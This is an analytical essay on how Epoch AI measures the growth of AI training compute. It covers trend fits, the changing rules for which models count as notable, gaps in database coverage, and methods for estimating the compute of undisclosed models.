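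The slowdown is also much better established than the growth rate that followed it. In Epoch AI's fits to the top ten, a trend with a bend fit better than a straight line by 38 BIC points with the AlphaGo systems and by 21 without them. Both differences are decisive on Lohn's scale, but the estimated growth rate after the bend was 3.3x/year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.2x/year without them.

Lohn thought the slowdown reflected rising costs and diminishing returns. He noted that the time between OpenAI's GPT models had roughly doubled with each generation, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He also allowed that compute for all models, including small ones, might be growing more smoothly, but he thought this would be hard to test without a representative dataset.

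Epoch AI tentatively offered a different explanation. Before 2018, developers ran experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they had to build large dedicated clusters, which took longer. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier listed the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of running huge clusters and limited budgets as possible causes of the slowdown. They also mentioned that companies might not be publishing their largest models, which would make growth appear to slow even if it hadn't.

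### Language models catching up

Restricting the list to language models nearly doubles the measured rate. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x/year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. A single line fitted to the ten largest language models gave 10x/year. A fit that allowed the growth rate to change placed the change around June 2020 and gave 5.0x/year after that, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

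Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started far below the frontier and caught up with it. Its table supports this. Training GPT-1, released in June 2018, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while ResNeXt, a recent image classifier, had taken almost 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 was larger than any earlier model. OpenAI had increased the training compute of its GPT models about 17,000-fold in that time, which was possible only because GPT-1 was so small. After 2020, the largest language models were also the largest models overall, so their growth could no longer exceed that of the frontier.

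Starting the fit in June 2017 makes the catch-up look a little cleaner than it was. Epoch AI chose that date because Google researchers published the transformer then, and because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models. But Google's translation system of September 2016, which the table also classes as a language model, had used about 900 times as much compute as the first transformer. A language model had therefore already reached the frontier before the fit begins. Including one more model wouldn't change a fit to the full list much, but this one shows that the 9.5x/year describes the rise of one design from a low starting point.

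For forecasts, the 5x/year growth since 2020 is the better guide because the catch-up can't be repeated. Epoch AI was less sure, and wrote that its evidence was also consistent with growth of up to 7x/year. Allowing a jump in the trend in 2020 instead of a bend would have raised the later growth rate to 6.7x/year, with almost the same BIC.

### One dataset, several rates

Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese models with those from the rest of the world shows how much such choices can change a result even when the definition and the data stay the same. Epoch AI divided the models in a 7 January 2025 copy of its database by whether at least one of the developers had its headquarters in China. It found the running top ten in each group, then kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. (Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text.) This order left out most language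 models from before 2020, because they weren't yet large enough for the overall top ten. The final lists had 60 models from outside China and 49 from China. Eleven compute values were imputed, which Epoch AI said made no noticeable difference to the result.

Epoch AI then tested every possible month for a break, requiring at least ten models in each part of the line. It normally chose the shape with the lowest BIC. If two shapes were within 2 points of each other, it chose the one that better predicted models left out of the fit, and if those results were within 5% of each other, it chose the simpler shape. This procedure gave a straight line at 4.8x/year for models from outside China, and a bend in October 2021 followed by 2.9x/year for Chinese models. The table shows the results of changing one choice at a time.

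| Choice | Outside China | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis, top ten | 4.8x/year | 2.9x/year |
| At least 5 models in each part of the line instead of 10 | 4.4x/year | not reported |
| Lowest BIC, even if the difference is tiny | 4.3x/year | 3.5x/year |
| Only the largest model at any time, since late 2021 | 4.2x/year | 3.1x/year |

For models outside China, a line with a bend in December 2019 had the lowest BIC, but it beat the straight line by less than 2 points. That gap was too small to clearly favor either shape, so the choice between 4.3x and 4.8x/year depended on a tie-breaking procedure. Epoch AI described its minimum of ten models per segment as somewhat arbitrary, and halving that minimum also produced a bend in late 2019.

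Epoch AI concluded that the scaling trends weren't highly sensitive to whether it used the top ten models or only the largest. That is fair for its main finding, since models outside China grew faster under every choice in the table. The choice matters more for a forecast, because the difference between 4.2x and 4.8x/year compounds to almost a factor of two over five years. For China, moving from 2.9x to 3.5x/year shortens the time needed to reach the January 2025 level of the leading models elsewhere from about two years to one and a half.

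### The rate Epoch AI publishes now

Epoch AI's current headline rate is for frontier language models, meaning those that were among the five largest at release. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI's 2025 study of how long training runs last, uses the same definition. For that study, Epoch AI first selected language models, then identified those among the five largest at release, and finally kept those from 2020 onwards. The remaining 42 models gave a growth rate of 4.8x/year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. In its comparison with China, Epoch AI instead picked the largest models before selecting by type. The order should matter little after 2020, when nearly all the largest models were language models.

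In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings put growth in training compute at roughly 5x/year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, and its trends dashboard, updated in November 2026, has the same rate. The 2024 figure was 4–5x/year, but the change doesn't mean growth has picked up, because the newer figure covers fewer years and only language models, for which Epoch AI had already found 5.0x/year in 2024.

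The rate may also describe a shorter period than 2020 to the present. According to the dashboard, the compute of the top five has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x/year, that takes 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI still listing Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run in September 2026. If growth had continued at 5x/year from Grok 4, the largest run by then would have used about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost seven times as much as Grok 4. Either no developer has trained such a model, or one has and its compute isn't publicly known.

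## The changing rules for which models count as notable

Epoch AI also fits a trend to notable models. According to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the fields in its database, 1,128 of the database's 3,731 models counted as notable in November 2026, and only 138 as frontier models. A small model can qualify as notable if many papers cite it or if it set a record on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The rules for notability have changed several times since 2022, and Epoch AI's own pages give different versions of the current rules.

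### Four versions of the entry rules

The table compares the rules in the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues with those in three Epoch AI sources, which are the *Epoch Database Guide* (last edited in February 2024), the data page as updated in September 2025, and the *Inclusion* section of the database's documentation as of June 2026. Under each set of rules, a model has to meet only one of the listed conditions to count as notable.

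| Version | Citations | Training cost | Use | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | over 1,000 | none | deployed in a notable context | important advance in the state of the art; historical importance |
| Guide, February 2024 | over 1,000 | none | significant use | state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark; historical relevance |
| Data page, September 2025 | over 1,000 | over $1 million | over a million monthly users | as in 2024 |
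| Documentation, June 2026 | over 5,000 | over $1 million or 1% of the costliest model, whichever is greater | over a million monthly users | state of the art; historical significance; staff discretion |

The 2022 rules were stricter than they appear in the table. Sevilla and colleagues mainly chose models that advanced the state of the art and also met one of the table's conditions. By 2024, a widely cited model could qualify without advancing the state of the art. Sevilla and colleagues also dropped five of their 123 models because those five used far less compute than other models of their time. Most of the five came from fields that were new to machine learning, such as poker and the card game Hanabi.

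Choosing notable models has always involved judgment. In 2022, models from 2020 onwards were selected that way, and the 2026 rules let staff add any model they consider equally notable, for example one that does an important task unusually cheaply for its quality. Staff can also accept that a model set a record without a benchmark result. They accepted GraphCast, a weather model, because its developers had compared it with rival models on a weather database. Epoch AI rejected *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a study of how results improve with scale, because it had few citations, used small models and didn't aim for a record. These decisions are sensible, but an outsider couldn't reconstruct the list from the written rules.

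### When the thresholds changed

Epoch AI probably added the cost rule in 2024. Neither the guide of February 2024 nor Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024 mentions cost, but by 22 October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) included high training costs among the grounds for notability. Epoch AI may have added the rule on 19 June 2024, when it revised its documentation for the launch of its data hub. The September 2025 data page is inconsistent about the rule. One answer in its FAQ lists four conditions, none of which concerns cost, while another includes models that cost over a million dollars.

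The change in the citation threshold is harder to date. The documentation listed 5,000 in June 2026, but the data page still listed 1,000 in July, October and November of that year. The data page's figure of 1,000 in September 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the old threshold still applied then. Epoch AI could have raised it at any time between May 2024 and June 2026.

As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and none of them mentions the citation threshold or the cost rule. An outdated web page doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because Epoch AI edited the data page between July and October 2026 to define frontier models as the top five instead of the top ten, and left the 1,000-citation threshold in place.

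Readers could check which threshold applies by searching the database for models that qualify only as "highly cited" and have 1,000 to 5,000 citations. If there are any, Epoch AI still uses the old threshold, at least for older entries. There may be few such models, because many qualify in several ways. Epoch AI's example entry, Meta's language model Llama 2-70B, qualifies by citations, cost, use and historical significance. The higher threshold evidently didn't shrink the list much, since the number of notable models grew from over 800 in October 2024 to 1,128 two years later.

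### Selecting models by their cost

The cost rule can affect the trend more directly than the other rules, because it selects models by something close to their training compute. Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and cost $1.1 million by Epoch AI's estimate, so $1 million bought roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP at the time. Extended to July 2023, the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted in 2022 reaches about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Models that qualified only by cost would mostly have been above that line, and adding them would have made the line steeper.

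With a fixed threshold of $1 million, this effect would fade as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest models grows 2.4x/year. If their compute grows 4.4x/year, a dollar buys about 1.8 times as much compute each year. The compute needed to pass the threshold then also rises about 1.8x/year. This is much slower than the trend line, so after a few years the rule would mostly add models below the line.

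The newer threshold of 1% avoids this by rising with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $300 million, others would need to cost at least $3 million, and Llama 2-70B would no longer qualify by cost. The wording doesn't specify whether Epoch AI compares a model with the most expensive one at the time of its release or the most expensive one to date. In the second case, every new record could remove older models from the list. Applying the rule also requires a cost estimate, which only 225 models in the database (6%) have.

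Older models have had more time to collect citations. In the guide, Epoch AI describes a script that updates citation counts every month, so a 2021 model could pass 1,000 citations in 2024 and only then be added to the notable models of 2021. With a threshold of 5,000, fewer models will ever qualify by citations, and those that do will take longer. A larger share of the notable models from recent years will then be ones that qualified by cost, use or benchmark records. These models are probably larger on average, so a higher citation threshold is likely to make measured growth slightly faster.

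### How models reach the database

The database has also grown considerably while its entry rules have changed. In autumn 2023 Epoch AI planned to add 1,000 models, and that October it checked existing entries for notable models it had not marked as notable. Staff, contractors and volunteers could submit entries, and Epoch AI paid outsiders who found missing ones. When the data hub launched, the database had over 800 notable models, and the number of models from 2010 onwards with compute estimates had more than tripled since the first paper.

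By September 2025, Epoch AI was running a weekly automated search for new releases, and staff were adding others by hand. The full database grew from 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 to 3,731 in November, or about eight a week. Most of these models aren't notable. Epoch AI also records models it comes across in other research, for example on AI for biology. Only 1,429 models (38%) have a training compute estimate, and even a notable model can't affect the fitted trend without one.

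Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models to its database within days of release, but less prominent ones may take months. Its coverage of older models is also thinner. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. It had 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mostly well-known ones from textbooks and reviews.

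Chinese models were probably underrepresented at first, since the 2022 selection favoured papers in English. Epoch AI later drew on a Chinese leaderboard of language models, and for its database of large-scale models (those above 10²³ FLOP) it searched news in fifteen languages besides English. But a search for large models will miss most small ones. If Epoch AI found many of its Chinese models this way, they would be larger on average than Chinese models as a whole, and their number would rise partly because the search had improved. Epoch AI's documentation has no separate assessment of its Chinese coverage.

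### What one missing small model can do

Suppose a database has three models from one year, trained with 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years later, each has a successor trained with sixteen times as much compute, which is growth of 4x/year. The average base-10 logarithm of training compute rises from 22 to 23.2, which correctly gives 4x/year.

Now suppose nobody has yet added the smallest successor. The average of the other two is 24.2, 2.2 OOM above the starting point, so measured growth is 12.6x/year. Adding the missing model brings measured growth back down to 4x/year, although no developer has slowed down and no compute estimate has changed.

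| Models in the database | Average logarithm, first year | Average logarithm, two years later | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 22.0 | 23.2 | 4.0x/year |
| Smallest missing from the later year | 22.0 | 24.2 | 12.6x/year |
| Smallest missing from the earlier year | 23.0 | 23.2 | 1.3x/year |
| Smallest missing from both years | 23.0 | 24.2 | 4.0x/year |

A gap in the database does not bias measured growth if it is the same in the first and last years compared. The database is probably missing small models from both years, because new models are added with a delay and coverage of older ones focuses on the famous. These errors partly cancel, but the recent gap shrinks as models are added, while old papers stay hard to find. Measured growth for a recent year is therefore likely to start too high and fall as Epoch AI adds the smaller models.

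### Why the long-run rate barely moved

Despite these changes, the published growth rate for notable models has stayed close to 4x/year. Sevilla and colleagues found 4.4x/year for 2010 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 3.8x to 5.3x. Epoch AI found 4.1x/year in 2024. Its September 2025 data page gives 4.4x/year in its headline, although the fit published under that headline gave 4.7x/year.

Much of the stability comes from the length of the period. Suppose a list has the same number of models for each year from 2010 to 2024, compute grows 4x/year, and missing small models make the 2024 average ten times too high. The slope formula then gives 4.2x/year, whereas the same error tripled the estimated growth rate over two years.

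Even so, the difference between 4.4x and 4.1x per year compounds to a factor of 2.7 over fourteen years, so a small change in the growth rate can move the recent end of the trend line a long way.

Some changes may also have cancelled out. Epoch AI got 3.2x/year when it fitted its 2024 database only up to June 2020, while the 2022 paper covered twenty more months and found 4.4x/year. Growth in those months may have been unusually fast, but the larger database probably also had more small models from the late 2010s. If so, the added models lowered the estimated rate, and data from after 2020 raised it again. Fitting the 2024 database up to February 2022 would show how much of the difference came from the added models.

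The mix of fields also affects the measured growth rate. In their 2022 data, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models (5.7x/year) and every 6.0 months for vision models (4.0x/year). A database that gains mostly language models will drift towards the faster rate even if neither field speeds up. However, a list with models of many sizes and kinds is less sensitive to any single group. Additions that resemble the existing models narrow the confidence interval without changing the slope.

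So the stable rate is decent evidence that the broad trend since 2010 was about 4x/year, but much weaker evidence about any particular year. Even within the 2022 data, the doubling time was 5.3 months for 2010 to 2016 (4.8x/year) and 6.7 months for 2016 to 2022 (3.5x/year).

### A claimed 44-fold jump in one year

DataHub, a site for open datasets, hosts a copy of Epoch AI's database called *Epoch Data on AI Models*. According to its chart description, the training compute of the median notable model grew about 3.8x/year from 2010 to 2022 and about 44x from 2023 to 2024, though the 44x figure comes from DataHub rather than Epoch AI.

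Comparing the medians of two neighbouring years gives none of the protection of a long fit. In the example with three models, suppose the successors appear after one year instead of two, each with four times the compute, and the smallest is again missing. The median starts at 10²² FLOP. The two remaining successors are at 4 × 10²² and 4 × 10²⁴, and halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is 4 × 10²³. Measured growth is 40x, although every model grew 4x. (Averaging the two values in plain FLOP, as most software does for a median, gives about 200x.)

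A real list has more than three models, but they also differ enormously in size. Epoch AI's 2024 fit had a mean squared error of 3.27. If this is in base-10 logarithms, which would match the width of the published interval, a typical notable model is about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the trend line, or a factor of 60. Suppose true growth was 4.4x and the logarithms follow a bell curve with that spread. For the listed models' median to grow 44x, the smallest two fifths of the 2024 models would have to be missing. That is a large share, especially since Epoch AI had had over a year to add them by 19 March 2026, the date DataHub gives for its copy. Slow citations and the cost rule could explain part of the gap.

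Chance could also explain some of it. With 50 compute estimates in each year and the same spread, random variation alone would put the measured change between roughly 0.8x and 24x in nine cases out of ten. 44x is outside that range, but chance combined with a modest shortage of small models could produce it.

The claimed growth of 44x/year could not be a lasting trend. DataHub's trend line ends in June 2025 at 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. If the median grew 44x/year while the largest models grew 5x/year, the median would catch up with the largest model in about a year. So a rise that fast could only be brief, or mostly a change in which models were on the list.

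The lines on DataHub's chart also don't match the stated growth rates. The line labelled 3.8x/year runs from 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2010 to 1.5 × 10²² in 2023, which is only 2.5x/year. To rise 3.8x/year, it would have to start at about 4 × 10¹⁴, which is also much closer to Sevilla and colleagues' trend in 2010. The line after 2023 rises about 26x/year, not 44x.

The page also says in one place that the database has over 2,800 models and in another that it has about 21,000. The larger number may be a count of lines of text rather than models, since a single entry with an abstract and notes can take up many lines. The file is 5.72 megabytes, which would leave only about 270 characters for each of 21,000 entries, too few for most abstracts. This mistake wouldn't necessarily affect the median, but it is another reason to recalculate the 44x figure from the data before using it.

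### Counting notable models by country

Adding a few models hardly changes a long-run growth rate, but it changes a count directly. The *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses Epoch AI's data to compare countries. It counts 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024. If Epoch AI later adds ten US models from that year, the count rises by a quarter.

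The figure of 40 comes from an early vintage (the data as they stood on a particular date). When the report came out in 2025, few papers from 2024 could have had 1,000 citations, and some less prominent models may still have been missing. Late additions would raise the count for 2024, and a stricter citation rule could lower it. Comparing the 40 with the next edition's count for 2025 would mix such revisions with real changes in what American developers released. A reader can isolate the revisions by comparing the counts for 2024 in both editions.

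National counts also depend on which country gets credit for a model. In October 2024, Epoch AI credited the United Kingdom with 6 large-scale models and the European Union with 14. By September 2025 the numbers were 41 and 45. New releases and better searching probably explain much of the European Union's rise, but British developers are unlikely to have released 35 such models in eleven months. Epoch AI may have started counting models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as both British and American.

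## Estimating the compute of models whose developers disclose nothing

A model can affect the compute trend only if someone can estimate its training compute, and the developers of the largest models rarely publish the total. In mid-2025, Epoch AI surveyed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risks", and found 33. It took the figure for one, Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement, estimated 24 itself, and gave no figure for the other eight, which included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

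### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes another four. The total for N parameters and D tokens is therefore

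C = 6 × N × D

If the developer trains on the data more than once, D includes the repeats. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N covers only the parameters in use.

The formula is a shortcut for adding up the operations in every layer. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's documentation, gives the full sum for the original 2017 transformer as 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token before the backward step. The backward step triples that. Google's researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's 2018 figure was about 10% higher. The shortcut would give a higher total, 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because it counts all 210 million parameters, including 62 million in word tables, where the model looks up values without multiplying.

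Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. The alternative is to start from the hardware, which usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

### Chips, time and utilization

A hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips.

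Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, OpenAI's image generator of 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning one of Nvidia's V100 chips running for 2,500 days or any equivalent combination. It didn't report the number format, which matters because chips run faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, as it would expect from a major company in 2020, and these give the V100 a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. With 86,400 seconds in a day and a utilization of 30%, the result is

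2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilization, the compute estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one V100 for a week, but the total could differ by a factor of four depending on the number format and chip settings, which they didn't report.

When developers publish enough, the two methods agree well. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI gets 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, and 7.7 × 10²³ from 1.7 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. But only 63 of the 3,731 models in the database (2%) have a value for utilization, and 860 (23%) have the number of chips.

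Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate a closed model's training compute from its cost. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported training cost by a cloud provider's prices to estimate the chip time, and from that estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

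### Working backwards from benchmark scores

If a developer publishes neither a model's design nor its hardware, researchers can still roughly estimate its training compute from its scores on public benchmarks, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose compute it knows, such as Meta's Llama 3 family, and fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median across benchmarks.

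The curves are sigmoids, which are shaped like a stretched S. Scores start near the level of guessing, rise steeply, and flatten out as they approach the maximum. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a standard form for the score s is

s = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where L and U are the lowest and highest possible scores, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives the imputed estimate:

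x = m + (1/k) × ln((s − L) / (U − s))

As s approaches U, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes very large, and small differences in the score produce large differences in imputed compute. Suppose a benchmark runs from 0 to 100%, with a midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP and k = 2. A rise from 50% to 52% increases the imputed compute by about 10%, while a rise from 95% to 97% increases it by about 85%, from 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Benchmarks on which leading models score near the maximum are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

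Better algorithms make the estimates too high. If a developer finds a way to reach the same scores with half the compute, a curve fitted to older models gives twice the true value. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but it thought models such as GPT-4o were probably more efficient still. If the curves stayed the same while efficiency doubled every year, the overestimate would also double every year, and true growth of 4x/year would look like 8x/year.

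Distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, has a similar effect, since the small model's scores partly reflect the compute used to train the larger one. Heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, also has this effect. Since September 2024, developers have used it to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough estimate that these techniques can match a model's performance with a tenth of the compute in the main training phase. A curve fitted to older models could therefore be wrong by almost a factor of ten, so Epoch AI didn't impute values for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model but came out later than the models it had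 imputed.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and imputing their values from the rest.

| Left out of the fit | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x too low |
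| All three Llama 3 models | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1x too low |
| | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2x too high |
| | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that needs no information from the developer. But the estimate for the largest Llama model was either 2.6 × 10²⁵ or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on whether the fit included the smaller Llama models, so the choice of comparison models alone can nearly double an estimate. The test included no model above 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest undisclosed models are probably well above that.

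Even accurate imputed values are unsuitable for some purposes. Epoch AI warns against using them to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

### Eleven values outside the main dataset

Epoch AI imputed the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for its comparison of Chinese models with those from elsewhere. It kept these values out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its other estimates, but used them in the comparison because leaving out such important models seemed worse.

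The imputed values barely affected the growth rates, which makes the trend more credible but doesn't confirm the values, because a moderate error shared by all of them would barely change the growth rate. Suppose all 11 models were among the 60 from outside China and came out in 2024, with the other 49 spread evenly over the preceding years. If every imputed value were 2.2 times too high, true growth of about 4.5x/year would appear as 4.8x/year, which is well within the usual uncertainty.

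By mid-2025, Epoch AI's survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP listed GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵, both still imputed. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ (the 10th to 90th percentiles). The range is more informative, given how little OpenAI has published about the model.

### Confident, likely and speculative

Epoch AI assigns its three confidence classes by how much of an estimate it had to assume.

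| Class | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | published figures, or one modest assumption such as utilization |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | further gaps, as with MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | plausible ranges for unpublished chips and training time |

Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry is GPT-4. The estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range exceeds the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI probably doesn't think GPT-4's compute is quite that uncertain. Its mid-2025 survey, which used different labels, called the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and reserved "speculative" for models such as o1 and Claude Opus 4.

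Epoch AI's confidence label describes the most uncertain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a decent compute estimate can therefore still be labeled speculative because its parameter count is a guess. Epoch has defined its confidence classes as 90% intervals only since 19 June 2024.

### How five estimates have changed

Epoch AI's changelog covers the documentation but not changes to individual estimates, so readers can follow a revision only by comparing publications from different dates.

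| Model | Release | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | Later estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (2024 review) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (mid-2025 survey) |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ (2024 review) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (mid-2025 survey) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (mid-2025 survey) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (current table) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (mid-2025 survey) | 2.1 × 10²⁶ (current table) |
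| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (September 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ (September 2026) |

The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra have been stable, but that may only be because no new evidence has appeared. There is one weak hint that the GPT-4 figure is slightly low. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That is less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ for it. If that assumption and Inflection's percentage are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

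The estimate for GPT-4.5 has the biggest revision, and its error was in the opposite direction to the usual bias of imputation. The value imputed from benchmark scores was less than a third of the current one. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending suggests why the imputed value was too low. It estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the training compute would be between 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the smallest cluster, the shortest time and 30% utilization) and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the largest cluster, the longest time and 50% utilization). Even the lower figure is well above the imputed value.

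OpenAI's own account also points to a very large training run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several. The model evidently scored lower than expected for its compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

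The estimate of Grok 3's training compute has fallen by about a quarter, although Epoch AI had labelled the earlier one "high-precision". Together with the revision to GPT-4.5's estimate, this lowers Grok 3's estimated compute from seven times GPT-4.5's to 1.7 times.

Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 on what it knew about the training of Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, arriving at 246 million H100-hours. It warned that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, that many hours would produce about 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies a utilization of 56%, a little above the usual range. Utilization would be closer to that range if xAI used a less precise and therefore faster number format for part of the run, if the total were lower, or if the run used more chip-hours.

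### What counts as training compute

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant, for instance by training it on good answers or by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's definition of training compute covers both pre-training and fine-tuning, but the separate column for fine-tuning has values for only 260 models (7%).

This definition includes post-training in the total, but an estimate may leave it out. The calculation for Llama 2-70B, for example, counts only the 2 trillion tokens of pre-training. Leaving out post-training made little difference when pre-training used about 100 times as much compute, which Epoch AI says was true of most language models until recently. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training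 that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Epoch AI points out that such growth can't last much longer than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the budget.

For OpenAI's reasoning models released or announced up to early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that post-training added between 1% and 30% to the base model's compute. Leaving out that much compute is a small error compared with the others. But once post-training uses about as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would cut the estimated total roughly in half.

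Estimates for reinforcement learning also depend on whether they count the compute a model uses to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the generated tokens, each token used in training takes 8 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so a count that ignores generation would be too low by a factor of 2.3. The large reduction in AlphaGo Zero's estimate may come from a similar choice about simulated games.

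Training data generated by another model is even harder to account for. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated some of its data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A larger model with a trillion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, which took another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training that larger model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model's total would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only its own training counts, 8 × 10²⁴ if generating the data also counts, and 9.8 × 10²⁵ if training the larger model counts too.

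DataHub's March 2026 copy of the database has separate columns for post-training compute, base-model compute and the compute used to generate synthetic data. If these columns were filled in, a reader could calculate the total under most of the rules. The columns don't help if the developer publishes nothing about any of the stages.

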